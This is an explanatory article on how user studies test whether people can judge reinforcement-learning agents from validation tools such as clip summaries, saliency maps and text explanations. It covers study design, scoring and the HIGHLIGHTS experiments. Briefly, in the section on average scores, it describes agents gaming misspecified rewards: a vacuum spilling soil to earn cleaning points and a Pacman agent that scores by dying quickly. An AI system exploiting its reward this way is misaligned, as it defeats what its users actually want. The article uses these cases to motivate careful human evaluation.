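# Can people judge whether a reinforcement-learning agent will perform well? Evidence from user studies of validation tools

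## What has to be judged, and what the tools show

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, chooses actions step by step in an environment such as a game, a simulated building or a real street. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts training adjusts the agent so that it receives more reward. Such agents play video games, steer robots and, in some experiments, recommend medical treatment.

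Before a reinforcement-learning agent goes into use, someone has to judge whether it will do its job. That person may be a developer about to release it, a buyer choosing between two products, or an operator deciding how much to leave to the machine. Researchers have built validation tools to help, such as video clips of the agent at work, explanations of its choices, and written descriptions of its behaviour. A smaller group of researchers has run user studies, in which people look at a tool's output and then answer questions about the agent. Most of the participants were crowd workers, who do short online tasks for pay, and most of the agents played simple games, so the results are only indirect evidence about how well developers would judge.

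### How an agent learns

Take a robot vacuum cleaner. At any moment it is in some state: a position in the flat, a battery level, whatever its sensors pick up. It can drive forward, turn, or head back to its dock. Suppose that its designer has set a reward of one point for each gram of dust, and a penalty of ten points if the battery dies away from the dock. The vacuum's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Early in training the policy is close to random, and the vacuum bumps about and strands itself; as training goes on, actions that led to more points become more likely. One recorded attempt at the task, from leaving the dock to the end of the clean, is a run. (The research literature also calls it a rollout or a trajectory.)

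The best action is often not the one that pays at once. With the battery at 12%, a pile of crumbs in the kitchen is worth five points now, but going for it will probably leave the vacuum stranded. Many agents handle this with Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. If the estimate is 3 for the crumbs and 20 for the dock, a policy that follows the higher Q-value sends the vacuum home. In the usual notation, which Milani, Topin and colleagues set out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the state is $s$, the action $a$, the policy $\pi$ and the reward at step $t$ is $r_t$. Written out in full, the quantity that the agent estimates is

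$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a \,\right]$$

where the agent follows $\pi$ after the first action, and $\gamma$, a number above 0 and at most 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Q-values are estimates that can be wrong, and an agent will act on them even when they are. A person usually can't check the policy by reading it, because in most current agents it is a neural network, a large set of numbers with no legible rules. Going through the states one at a time doesn't work either. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose state combines speed, weather, road conditions and readings from several kinds of sensor. Even a very experienced driver has never encountered or thought about many of these combinations.

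### Why the average score does not settle it

The obvious way to test an agent is to run it on its task many times and average the reward. This is easy and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but the average can be misleading.

An average score hides rare failures. If the vacuum falls down the stairs in one run out of a thousand and scores nothing on that run, its average drops by only 0.1%. A test of 30 runs would miss a failure this rare about 97% of the time. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) criticised the standard practice of its day as highly inefficient at detecting rare, catastrophic failures and liable to create "a false sense of safety". It proposed adversarial testing, a deliberate search for situations in which an agent fails. Small test sets remain common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested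 each agent with 30 runs per game, which was plenty for the large effects they were looking for but would be far too few to detect a one-in-a-thousand fall.

An average score also covers only the conditions of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it meets in use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a change in the probabilities of the agent's possible runs between training and use, while the policy stays the same. The paper illustrates this with a small grid of four rooms. During training, the agent always starts in the top-left room and, once it is good at the task, takes nearly the same path to the goal every time. It never enters the top-right room. If it later has to start there, its past score and any recordings of its past runs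 include no behavior from that room.

Frost and colleagues sort such shifts into five types. For each type, they argue whether recordings from the training environment could help a person foresee the agent's behaviour, provided the recordings start from a wide spread of places. The last column below gives their reasoning. Their user study tested only type A, so the column has no measured results for the other types. The vacuum examples are added for illustration.

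| Shift | What changes | For the vacuum | Could varied recordings from training help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent starts somewhere it could have reached in training but did not | It starts in the bedroom, not the hall | Yes |
| B | It starts somewhere it could not have reached | It starts behind a door that stayed shut throughout training | Unlikely |
| C | The layout changes in a way that barely affects how the agent represents its surroundings | A strip of skirting board is missing | Yes |
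| D | Actions have different effects everywhere | Every floor is freshly waxed | Unlikely |
| E | Actions have different effects in a few spots | One rug slides | Partly: they show how the agent carries on afterwards, but give no warning of the slide |

Blüml and colleagues measured how much a shift lowers agents' scores on Atari games, the old console games on which researchers most often test these agents. The original games come without variations, as *HackAtari* (2024) pointed out, so a high score on them is no evidence of general skill. Blüml and colleagues created variations by overwriting values in the games' memory. These changes mostly made the games easier, such as one that stops all the cars in the road-crossing game Freeway. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested still lost a significant part of its score. They also recruited 128 people online to practise one game each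 for 10 to 15 minutes and then play the original and a changed version, and the people adapted far better than the agents. Some agents did better than others. Agents that work from a list of objects on the screen, rather than raw pixels, lost about 20% in one design, and one of the pixel-based agents, IMPALA, still averaged above the level of expert human players on the changed games.

The reward itself may also differ from what the user wants. A vacuum that earns a point per gram of dirt would score well by knocking over a plant pot each morning and cleaning up the soil. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a mismatch in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* ("XRL" is short for explainable reinforcement learning). One of their agents for the maze game Ms. Pacman loses half a point for every time step it stays alive, so it can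 get a good score by dying quickly. A table of scores, each measured by the agent's own reward, would not distinguish it from an agent that plays well.

Where someone can simulate the conditions of use and define success, running the agent there and counting its successes seems better than relying on people's impressions. But the person in charge often cannot do either. Frost and colleagues note that nobody knows the exact conditions of use before deployment, and they have to assume a range of likely starting points. The plant pot is a failure that nobody thought to include in the score. A person watching the vacuum at work might notice it.

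### What the tools put on the screen

The simplest tool is a behaviour summary, a short set of clips from an agent's runs. A program selects the clips, often by looking for states where the Q-values of the best and worst actions are far apart, because a mistake there would lose the most reward. For the vacuum, the summary might show ten seconds at the top of the stairs instead of ten minutes on the carpet. Milani and colleagues warn that this rule picks out extreme moments and gives little idea of how they fit together.

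A saliency map is an overlay that marks the parts of the input that most influenced an action. One way to make it is to blur the picture patch by patch and measure how much the policy's output changes each time. A reward decomposition splits the agent's expected reward into its sources, usually shown as bars, so that $Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$ with one term for each source $c$. The vacuum's 3 points for the crumbs might consist of 12 for dust and −9 for the danger of a dead battery, and its 20 points for the dock might consist of 21 for dust and −1 for that danger. The designer has to divide up the reward before training starts, so adding this display to a finished agent requires further training. A counterfactual image is a picture of the state with the smallest change that would have made the agent act differently. For example, it might show the same kitchen with the battery at 40%, a state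 in which the vacuum goes for the crumbs.

Text summaries describe the agent's behaviour in words, either by filling in a template or by generating sentences freely. Some systems learn to write them from people's explanations of similar actions. Milani and colleagues caution that the resulting summaries can be plausible without being valid, since they reflect how a person would have reasoned. Formal rules, the strictest format, include decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no questions about the state that end in an action. The tree may be the agent's policy itself, or it may have been trained to imitate a neural network, in which case whoever studies it is studying an approximate copy.

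Saliency maps, reward decompositions and counterfactual images each explain one decision at a time, while clips and complete rule sets are meant to convey the agent's overall strategy. Text can do either. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a medical agent. An explanation of one decision gives the reasons for prescribing a particular drug to a particular patient, whereas a summary shows what the agent would prescribe for a range of patients.

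### Showing, inferring, deciding

Accurate information on the screen does not guarantee a correct belief in the viewer. Blüml and colleagues recount a case that Delfosse and colleagues had found in Pong, the table-tennis game with two paddles and a ball. Saliency maps of agents trained on Pong light up the ball and both paddles. A viewer will naturally conclude that the agent follows the ball and keeps an eye on its opponent. In fact the agent estimates the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle, which the game moves up and down with the ball. Hide that paddle, or change how it moves, and the agent plays worse. The map was correct about which regions mattered; the error lay in the story that the viewer attached to it. (That viewers fall for this is the researchers' own observation. The people in the study by Blüml and colleagues played games and did not interpret maps.)

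People's decisions about an agent depend on more than how they expect it to behave. Suppose that a behaviour summary shows the vacuum stopping at the stairs ten times out of ten. One owner infers that it always stops and leaves it unattended upstairs. Another infers the same but buys a stair gate anyway, because the vacuum was expensive. A third doubts the clips but leaves the vacuum unattended because their home has no stairs. Knowing only the owners' beliefs or only their decisions would not be enough to infer the other.

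Each link needs its own kind of evidence. Whether a tool's output matches the agent is a question of fidelity, which a computer can often measure without human participants. Testing what people infer requires participants, a known right answer and the score expected from guessing. Earlier research cited by Amir and colleagues gives reason to expect errors in these inferences. It found that people's mental models of machines were incomplete and unstable, and that people had difficulty using them to predict what a machine would do. For the last link, Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose the term actionability, the ability of an explanation to affect or change what people do. Actionability alone is a weak standard, because a misleading saliency map that persuades an operator to trust a bad agent also changes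 behaviour.

### How seldom researchers have asked people

Most work on these tools covers only the first link. Towers and colleagues report that Milani and colleagues surveyed 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning and found user studies in only 16 of them, about 22%. That count comes from the survey's 2024 journal version. The 2022 version found a similar share, 12 of 49 papers, or 24%. Both figures come from samples of the literature. For the 2022 version, Milani and colleagues drew what they considered a representative sample from 92 published papers, all about single agents and all with explainability or interpretability as a stated aim.

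Even 22% probably overstates how often researchers have tested what people infer, because a user study may only ask participants whether they liked the explanation. Milani and colleagues object that believing a tool is useful does not prove that it is. Three years later, Gyevnar and Towers found that researchers still relied on participants' reports of their own confidence or understanding to claim success.

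*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that roughly 0.7% of papers on explainable AI included a human evaluation. That is lower than the share in the survey of reinforcement learning, but the two figures are hard to compare because one covers the entire literature and the other a small, selected sample. Of the 237 papers that explicitly claimed their output was explainable to humans, 56% had tested the claim with people. Many of these tests were weak. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, yes or no, and others compared the new method with an alternative that had grammatical errors or faulty logic. *Position*, which argues that explainable AI cannot advance without better user studies, examined 607 papers that included a user study and found that most lacked features such as a comparison with a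 baseline. Without a baseline, readers cannot tell whether participants would have judged just as well with no explanation.

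## Setting up the test: the decision, the right answer and the chance level

Suppose the maker of the robot vacuum wants to know whether a behaviour summary helps people decide which homes they can safely leave it in. The company could show the clips to a hundred people, ask them a question and count the right answers. Whether the count is informative depends on choices the researchers make beforehand, starting with which question to ask.

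### The question put to participants

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, set out what an experiment needs before anyone can call a participant's decision good or bad. There must be a fact $\theta$ that the participant doesn't know, for instance whether the vacuum will finish the clean in a particular home. There must be some evidence about it, such as the clips. The participant picks an action $a$ from a fixed list, say "accept" or "refuse", and a scoring rule $S(a,\theta)$ fixes how many points each choice earns in each case. If $q$ is the belief that a perfectly rational viewer would form from the evidence, the best decision is the action with the highest expected score:

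$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q}\,[\,S(a,\theta)\,]$$

Under this definition, luck doesn't affect whether a decision is right. An owner who accepts a vacuum that succeeds in 99 homes out of 100 hasn't made a mistake if it fails in theirs.

Towers and colleagues observe that earlier user studies concentrated on whether people could predict an agent's next action, which is a different task from judging whether it will perform well. Prediction is one of several measures in Gyevnar and Towers's catalogue of ways to test an explanation without asking people for their opinions. The table lists the five measures they propose for checking an agent before release or after a failure. The vacuum questions and the last column are additions to their list.

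| Measure | Question about the vacuum | Strengths and weaknesses | Distance from a deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it move now? | Easy to check; can be easy to guess; explains little about long runs | Far |
| Sub-goal | What is it trying to do over the next minute? | Informative about long runs; no agreed definition of a sub-goal | Moderate |
| Goal | Is it collecting dust or protecting its battery? | Easy to score; needs several reward functions and an agent trained on each | Closer, but silent on competence |
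| Counterfactual | What would have to change for it to turn round? | Easy to check a proposed change; costly to prove that it is the smallest | Closer if conditions of use will differ |
| Time taken | None: a timer runs in the background | Easy to record; very noisy | Measures the effort of judging, not the judgement |

Predicting an agent's next action is very different from deciding whether to deploy it, because a run can contain thousands of actions. If the vacuum drives straight ahead 90% of the time, a participant who always answers "forward" scores 90%. Even a participant who also predicts every turn may not know that the battery dies in half the runs. The measure also limits which tools can be tested, since an explanation that mentions the next action reveals the answer.

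Asking people to name the agent's goal is closer to the decision about whether to release it. An agent with the wrong goal shouldn't be released, though one with the right goal may still be bad at reaching it. Counterfactual questions matter most when the agent will face new conditions. For example, an owner who knows that a closed door would send the vacuum in circles can keep the doors open. For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers also suggest scoring the team's results and counting how often its members get in each other's way. These measures reflect actual use, but a team can do well without any explanation, and the results come only after someone has decided to deploy the agent.

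The catalogue doesn't include a plain accept-or-refuse question. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) comes fairly close with a task in which participants saw pairs of Pacman agents and chose which one they would like to play on their behalf, given a certain aim. Spotting a broken agent was not enough, because an agent may suit one aim and not another. But participants had to choose one of the two agents, whereas a buyer can reject both products.

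People at work have still more options. Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about AI recommendation systems and listed 60 actions the participants would take or want to take in response. Some of these took place away from the screen, such as phoning a pharmacist or talking to another teacher. Neither group was judging a reinforcement-learning agent, but a careful developer would probably also want a third option, to run more tests.

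### Where the right answer comes from

How hard it is to establish the right answer depends on what participants are asked. If the question is about the agent's next action, researchers can run the policy to find out. If it is about the agent's goal, the answer can come from training. Towers and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of four reward functions, so they knew which goal each agent had. This method is imperfect, though. Their agents sometimes made moves that looked poor to anyone who knew the goal, and a viewer could name the wrong goal because the agent pursued it badly. The right answer is harder to establish for sub-goals, which researchers may have to label by hand.

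Some true answers are useless for scoring. Huber and colleagues asked participants which objects on the screen mattered most to an agent's strategy. Every agent relied heavily on Pacman's own position, so the researchers gave all participants the point for Pacman, whether or not they selected it.

The right answer to a deployment decision depends on how the agent performs where it will be used. Outside the laboratory this is often unknown, but an experimenter can build the new conditions, run the agent there many times and hide the results from the participants. The experimenter must also define success and specify whether "accept" refers to a single run or to all later use in that home.

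### Why 76% correct can be worse than 72%

A hypothetical agent succeeds in 80 of 100 situations and fails in 20. For each situation, participants see a validation tool's output and either accept or refuse the agent. Person A accepts the agent in 72 of the 80 situations where it succeeds, but refuses it in only 4 of the 20 where it fails. Person B is more suspicious, accepting 56 of the successes and refusing 16 of the failures. A is right 76 times and B 72 times, so A looks like the better judge.

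The table adds three people who never look at the tool. In the table, the penalty is 10 points for accepting the agent where it fails and 1 point for refusing it where it would have succeeded.

| Participant | Good cases accepted (of 80) | Bad cases refused (of 20) | Correct | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 72 | 4 | 76% | 55% | 168 |
| Person B | 56 | 16 | 72% | 75% | 64 |
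| Always accepts | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% | 200 |
| Always refuses | 0 | 20 | 20% | 50% | 80 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 40 | 10 | 50% | 50% | 140 |

The chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 50% correct. The constant-answer score, which someone gets by giving the same answer every time, is 80%. A and B both score well above the chance level but below the constant-answer score, so beating chance does not show that the tool works.

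Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of always saying yes. It is the average of the accuracy on good cases and the accuracy on bad cases:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{good cases accepted}}{\text{all good cases}} + \frac{\text{bad cases refused}}{\text{all bad cases}}\right)$$

For A this is 55%, the average of 90% and 20%, and for B it is 75%, the average of 70% and 80%. Anyone who always gives the same answer gets exactly 50%.

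A does worse when accepting a bad case carries a penalty of 10 and refusing a good one a penalty of 1. It accepts 16 bad cases and refuses 8 good ones, for a total penalty of 16 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 168. That is worse than tossing a coin, and more than twice the penalty for refusing every case unseen. A's acceptances carry almost no information, since the agent succeeds in 72 of the 88 cases A accepts (82%), compared with 80% of all cases. The agent succeeds in 56 of the 60 cases B accepts (93%). With these penalties, accepting is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10 in 11, about 91%.

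The best constant answer therefore depends on the points lost for each kind of mistake as well as on the share of good cases. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) defines it as the action with the highest expected score given only the prior odds. Here, accepting everything loses 2 points per case on average and refusing everything loses 0.8, so a participant has to lose less than 0.8 points per case to do better than a constant answer.

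The ranking changes if the two errors are weighted differently. If a wrong acceptance counts $c$ times as much as a wrong refusal, A's total is $16c + 8$ and B's is $4c + 24$, so B does better when $c$ is above 4/3. B beats both constant answers only when $c$ is between 1.5 and 14. Below that range it would be better to accept everything, and above it to refuse everything. Balanced accuracy also weights the errors. With four good cases for every bad one, it ranks people exactly as $c = 4$ would. Researchers who report the two accuracies separately let readers apply their own weights.

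The best attainable score matters as well as the chance level. If the clips from a good home and a bad home look identical, even a perfect viewer can't score 100%. Hullman and colleagues found that researchers rarely compared participants' scores with the best attainable score, even when they had given participants enough information to reach it.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021, and found that 39 posed a question their own definition could cover. All 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 had given participants, in at least one condition, enough information to work out the best decision. In the invented example, someone who was never told the prices might reasonably treat both mistakes as equally bad, in which case A's leniency wouldn't show poor judgement. Researchers could still say that one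 randomly assigned group did better than another, but not that A had decided badly.

### What to compare the tool with

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a baseline group that receives no explanation, partly to show whether participants are guessing or favouring one answer. Researchers also need to decide what this group sees. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which used agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II, the no-explanation group still received a description of the agent's visible behaviour. This is a tougher comparison than showing participants nothing, and a fairer one if the tool is meant to explain behaviour that people can already watch.

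Random clips of the same total length are the natural comparison for a behaviour summary. If selected clips beat no clips but do no better than random ones, people benefited from watching the agent but not from the selection rule. Another useful comparison is a bare success rate, such as "it succeeded in 80 of 100 tests", which takes seconds to read and is enough to find the best constant answer. A video tool that leaves people at A's level would be worse than that sentence, at least for anyone who knew the prices.

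Testing a tool with several parts requires several comparisons. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes a laboratory study with four groups, all of which saw the game and the agent's actions. One group saw nothing else, one also saw saliency maps, one also saw reward bars, and one saw both. This design can show whether the parts help separately or only in combination, which a comparison of just the first and last groups could not.

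Even a well-chosen control group may not rule out the possibility that people respond to the mere presence of an explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, therefore added a group that read placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but tell the reader nothing new.

### Who sees what, and who understands it

In a between-subjects design, each participant uses only one version of the tool, so nothing they learn from one version can affect how they handle another. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a typical randomised trial, with 33 people in the group without explanations and 37 in the group with them. The disadvantage is that the groups may differ by chance, and with about 35 people in each, a few unusually able participants can shift the average.

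In a within-subjects design, every participant uses every tool. Towers and colleagues gave each of their 100 participants four explanation tools, with four questions on each. This is efficient because each person serves as their own comparison, but someone who has just watched videos of an agent may read its saliency maps differently, and people get tired as they go. Towers and colleagues randomised the order of tools and questions, which spreads these effects evenly but doesn't remove them. In a deployment decision, people also can't forget good evidence they have already seen about an agent, so each tool needs a different agent or situation.

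Participants who misunderstand the task add noise in any study design. Hullman and colleagues point out that any test of human judgement also tests whether people understood the instructions. Towers and colleagues removed participants who got both introductory questions wrong, then asked a comprehension question about each tool. Several participants still reported confusion. Towers and colleagues wrote that next time they would explain the tools better and add attention checks during the survey to catch people who click through without reading.

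An attention check is much easier to pass than a comprehension check. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked crowd workers questions such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 17 of 200 in one experiment and 11 of 113 in another based on their answers. Passing such a check shows that participants are paying attention, but not whether they can read a reward decomposition. With a strict comprehension check, however, the results describe only people who grasped the tool quickly, so a tool that half of its users can't follow may look excellent among the rest. Researchers should therefore report how many people they excluded from each group.

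### Paying for good decisions

Crowd workers have no personal stake in how well an agent performs, so payment is the main way to make them care about a mistake, but many experiments pay the same for any answer. Towers and colleagues paid everyone £5 for a survey with a median duration of about 14 minutes. Participants in the world-models study were promised an extra 50 cents for high-quality responses, but everybody received it. In a review of 97 papers on decisions that crowd workers made with AI, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, found that 52 mentioned a bonus and that researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount. The review left out studies of debugging, so it offers little direct evidence about tests of agents before release.

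In the invented example, paying a bonus for each correct answer would backfire. At one penny per correct answer, always accepting earns 80 pence, while B's more careful answers earn 72, so a sensible participant would stop looking at the clips. If the researchers then scored the answers by decision cost, they would mark participants down for behaviour the bonus had rewarded. Hullman and colleagues insist on using the same rule for pay and analysis, and found that 25 of the 39 studies they reviewed had used different rules.

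To match the two, researchers could give each participant £2 at the start and deduct 10 pence for each wrong acceptance and 1 penny for each wrong refusal. A would then keep 32 pence, B would keep £1.36, and someone who accepted everything would keep nothing. But someone who refused everything would keep £1.20, so B would earn only 16 pence more for judging a hundred cases. Hullman and colleagues warn that money will seem to have no effect when the information is worth so little to the participant. Researchers can calculate this difference in earnings before recruiting anyone, and change the amounts or the mix of cases if it is too small.

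Bonuses can also target particular kinds of effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes a scheme that pays 6 pence extra for independent effort when the AI's confidence is below 50%, and nothing extra otherwise, to encourage people to think hardest where their own judgement adds most. It is unclear whether incentives change results in general. Only a few experiments in the review by Kaur and colleagues deliberately varied incentives. One found that rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI, and another found that the amount at stake had no effect on trust, at least within the narrow range it tested.

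### Ten answers from one person are not ten people

Recruiting people is expensive, so researchers usually ask each participant several questions. These answers are not independent, because a trusting person tends to accept the agent repeatedly and someone who has misread the saliency map will keep misreading it.

The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, measures how similar answers from the same person are, compared with answers from different people. At 0 they are no more alike than strangers' answers, and at 1 they are identical. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, for studies that assign whole groups (such as seminar classes) to one condition:

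$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho\,(m-1)$$

where $m$ is the group's size. In a between-subjects study of agents, the "group" is one participant and $m$ is the number of answers they give. With 10 answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. A hundred answers from ten people then carry as much information as about 36 independent ones. (The figure of 0.2 is an assumption. The educational guide reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, with a very wide range, but its groups are classes of students.)

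Suppose that 60 of the 100 answers are correct, where guessing would give 50%. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, and the result could barely be distinguished from guessing. If they carry only as much information as 36 independent answers, the margin is about 16 points, and the result can't be distinguished from guessing. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the same mistake in medical surveys, where ignoring the grouping of patients by practice generally makes confidence intervals too narrow.

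Asking each person more questions adds less and less information. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, ten people can never supply more information than 50 independent answers, however many questions they answer. A hundred people who answer one question each supply 100. Within-subjects comparisons are less affected, because a person's general trustfulness influences their answers about both tools and largely cancels out when researchers subtract one score from the other.

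The number of agents also limits what a study can show. Towers and colleagues collected 1,600 answers about only four trained agents, one for each goal. More participants would have given a more precise estimate of how well people interpret those four agents, but researchers would need to train more agents to learn whether the result holds for others.

### Why satisfaction ratings cannot replace decisions

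Asking people whether they liked a tool is much easier than testing their judgement, but their ratings have no right answer. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a typical survey, in which participants completed a set of prediction tasks and then rated the explanations on five-point scales for qualities such as completeness, usefulness and trust.

Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in 2020 show how much liking and performance can differ. Participants saw photographs of meals and the output of a simulated AI system that judged whether the fat content was above a certain level. The system was right 75% of the time, and its explanations either showed similar meals or listed the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answer, which is a proxy task, an artificial exercise that stands in for the decision of real interest.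 In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with both the system's advice and its explanations.

In the prediction task, 62% of participants said they would prefer to work with the version that showed similar meals. In the decision task, 63% preferred the version that showed ingredient lists. Prediction scores were 64% with both kinds of explanation. When people made their own decisions and the system's advice was wrong, they reached the right answer 63% of the time with similar meals and 48% with ingredient lists. Prediction scores would therefore not have helped a designer choose between the versions, and following the decision-makers' preferences would have meant choosing the one with which people caught fewer of the system's errors.

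Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the cause is effort. Someone who has to predict the system's answer must study its explanation, while someone making a decision can skim the explanation and take the advice. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same setup and got the same main results. The advice concerned single photographs, so it is unclear how much the results apply to agents that act over time. Still, predicting an agent's next action is the same sort of proxy, and the results are a good reason not to use it in place of a deployment decision.

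Shymanski and colleagues examined ratings directly in a 2025 experiment. They taught crowd workers two chess tactics through up to ten practice puzzles, then gave them five test puzzles without help. After a mistake in practice, a computer recommended the best move. One group received only the recommendation. Another also read a placebic explanation, for example that the move was "the most advantageous". A third group read an actionable explanation, which named the tactic, such as a pawn attacking the king and a rook at once. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves.

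The test score was 1 divided by the square root of moves times seconds, so accurate, fast attempts scored higher. After the researchers discarded unfinished, very slow and very error-prone attempts, 208 test attempts by 70 people remained. The average score was 0.129 with actionable explanations, 0.102 with placebic ones and 0.110 with none. Only the difference between actionable and placebic explanations was statistically significant. Among the 96 people who completed the ratings, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the agent, or in how much they thought the explanations explained.

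So the ratings did not identify the explanations that had taught people more than filler did. But the evidence is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The data did not support its starting claim that almost any explanation makes people more satisfied than none. The researchers also took the lack of a significant difference in satisfaction between placebic and actionable explanations as support for their hypothesis that the two satisfy people equally. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The filtering removed 163 of the 371 test attempts, which may have made the groups no longer comparable.

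The scoring was also flawed because the bonus and the analysis used different rules. Participants lost 20% of a puzzle's bonus for each mistake, but the analysis also penalized them for every second they took. An earlier rule paid only for flawless puzzles, which gave people no reason to be careful after their first error. Participants were learning chess and never had to decide whether the computer was good enough to use.

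Ratings are still worth collecting alongside decisions. Buçinca and colleagues recommend this because trust and preference may predict whether people will pay attention to a system at all. Developers won't use a validation tool they find tedious, however well it performed in a study where participants had to use it. Low ratings for understanding can also help researchers notice a badly worded survey before they blame the tool.

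The most useful rating may be confidence in each answer, because researchers can check it against the ground truth. Gyevnar and Towers warn that a person with a strong false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who had no explanation. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish a hesitant mistake from a confident one, though a hesitant person might run another test before release. Towers and colleagues collected confidence ratings for every answer and found only a weak link between confidence and accuracy.

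## Choosing the better agent from selected clips

A buyer choosing between two robot vacuums could watch a video summary of each one's behaviour. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) presented an algorithm of the same name that selects the clips for such summaries. They tested whether people who watched the summaries picked the better of two agents playing Ms. Pacman. *From Actions to Words* (2025) used this algorithm as the video baseline in a user study of written summaries.

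### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its moments

HIGHLIGHTS gives every state an importance score, which is the gap between the agent's highest and lowest Q-values there:

$$I(s) = \max_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a) - \min_{a} Q^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Suppose that at the top of the stairs the vacuum's Q-values are 14 for turning back and −30 for driving on. The state's importance is the difference, 44. In the middle of the carpet, where the values might be 15 and 14, the importance is 1. Amir and Amir use driving as their example. In a city, it hardly matters which turn a driver takes if the next one leads to a similar arrival time, but missing a highway exit can cause a long delay.

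A single frame would tell a viewer very little, so the algorithm saves a clip around each moment it picks:

1. Run the trained agent in simulation and calculate the importance of each state it reaches.
2. If the summary still has room, add the current state. If the summary is full, compare the current state with the least important one in it, and replace that one if the new state scores higher.
3. Let the agent continue for 10 steps, then save the latest 40 states as the clip. It shows 29 states before the chosen moment, the moment itself and 10 states after it.
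4. Consider no new states until 50 steps after the chosen moment, so that clips don't overlap.
5. Stop after 50 simulations and show whichever clips are left.

Amir and Amir limited the summary to five clips, so a viewer saw 200 states from 50 simulations. The pause in step 4 can exclude important states. If the vacuum hesitates at a doorway and reaches the stairs 20 steps later, the summary may include the doorway but not the stairs, at least in that run, because the doorway clip ends after 10 steps.

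The most important moments may also be nearly identical. If a vacuum visits the stairs in every run, all five clips could show stairs. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (short for "diversity") changes step 2 to avoid this. It compares the new state only with the most similar state already in the summary. This requires a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between their numerical features.

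For example, suppose a summary has room for three clips and holds two visits to the stairs, with importance 44 and 42, and one low-battery moment, with importance 17. The vacuum then reaches the stairs again, with importance 43. HIGHLIGHTS drops the battery clip because its score is lowest, so the viewer gets three clips of stairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new visit with the earlier visit it more closely resembles and either replaces that visit or changes nothing, so the battery clip stays.

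### The Pacman experiments

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pacman, who eats pellets in a maze while ghosts chase her. After eating a large pellet, she can briefly eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The weakest agent trained for 200 games and averaged 2,262 points, the middle agent trained for 400 and averaged 2,732, and the strongest trained for 2,000 and averaged 3,826. Amir and Amir used these averages to determine which agent was better.

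The participants were crowd workers, 40 in the first experiment and 48 in the second. After a tutorial and a quiz on the rules, they watched videos of two agents, without the score, and chose one to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned 10 cents on top of a base payment of $1.50. Everyone judged all three pairs of agents with all three kinds of video, making nine choices per person. Because the researchers randomised which agent appeared on the left, guessing and always choosing the same side would each be correct 50% of the time on average.

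The first experiment compared HIGHLIGHTS with two baselines. One showed the first five clips of the agent's play, roughly what a viewer with limited time would see by watching from the start. The other showed five random clips. The second experiment replaced the first-clips baseline with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

Amir and Amir plotted the shares of correct choices in bar charts and compared them using odds ratios. The odds are the number of correct choices divided by the number of wrong ones, and an odds ratio is one video's odds divided by another's.

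| Comparison | Experiment | Odds ratio | Where the difference was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against first clips | 1 | 12.09 | All three pairs of agents |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 1 | 2.38 | Middle against strongest only |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 2 | 3.06 | All three pairs |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 2 | 5.15 | All three pairs |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS | 2 | 4.2 (weakest against middle) | Weakest against middle only |

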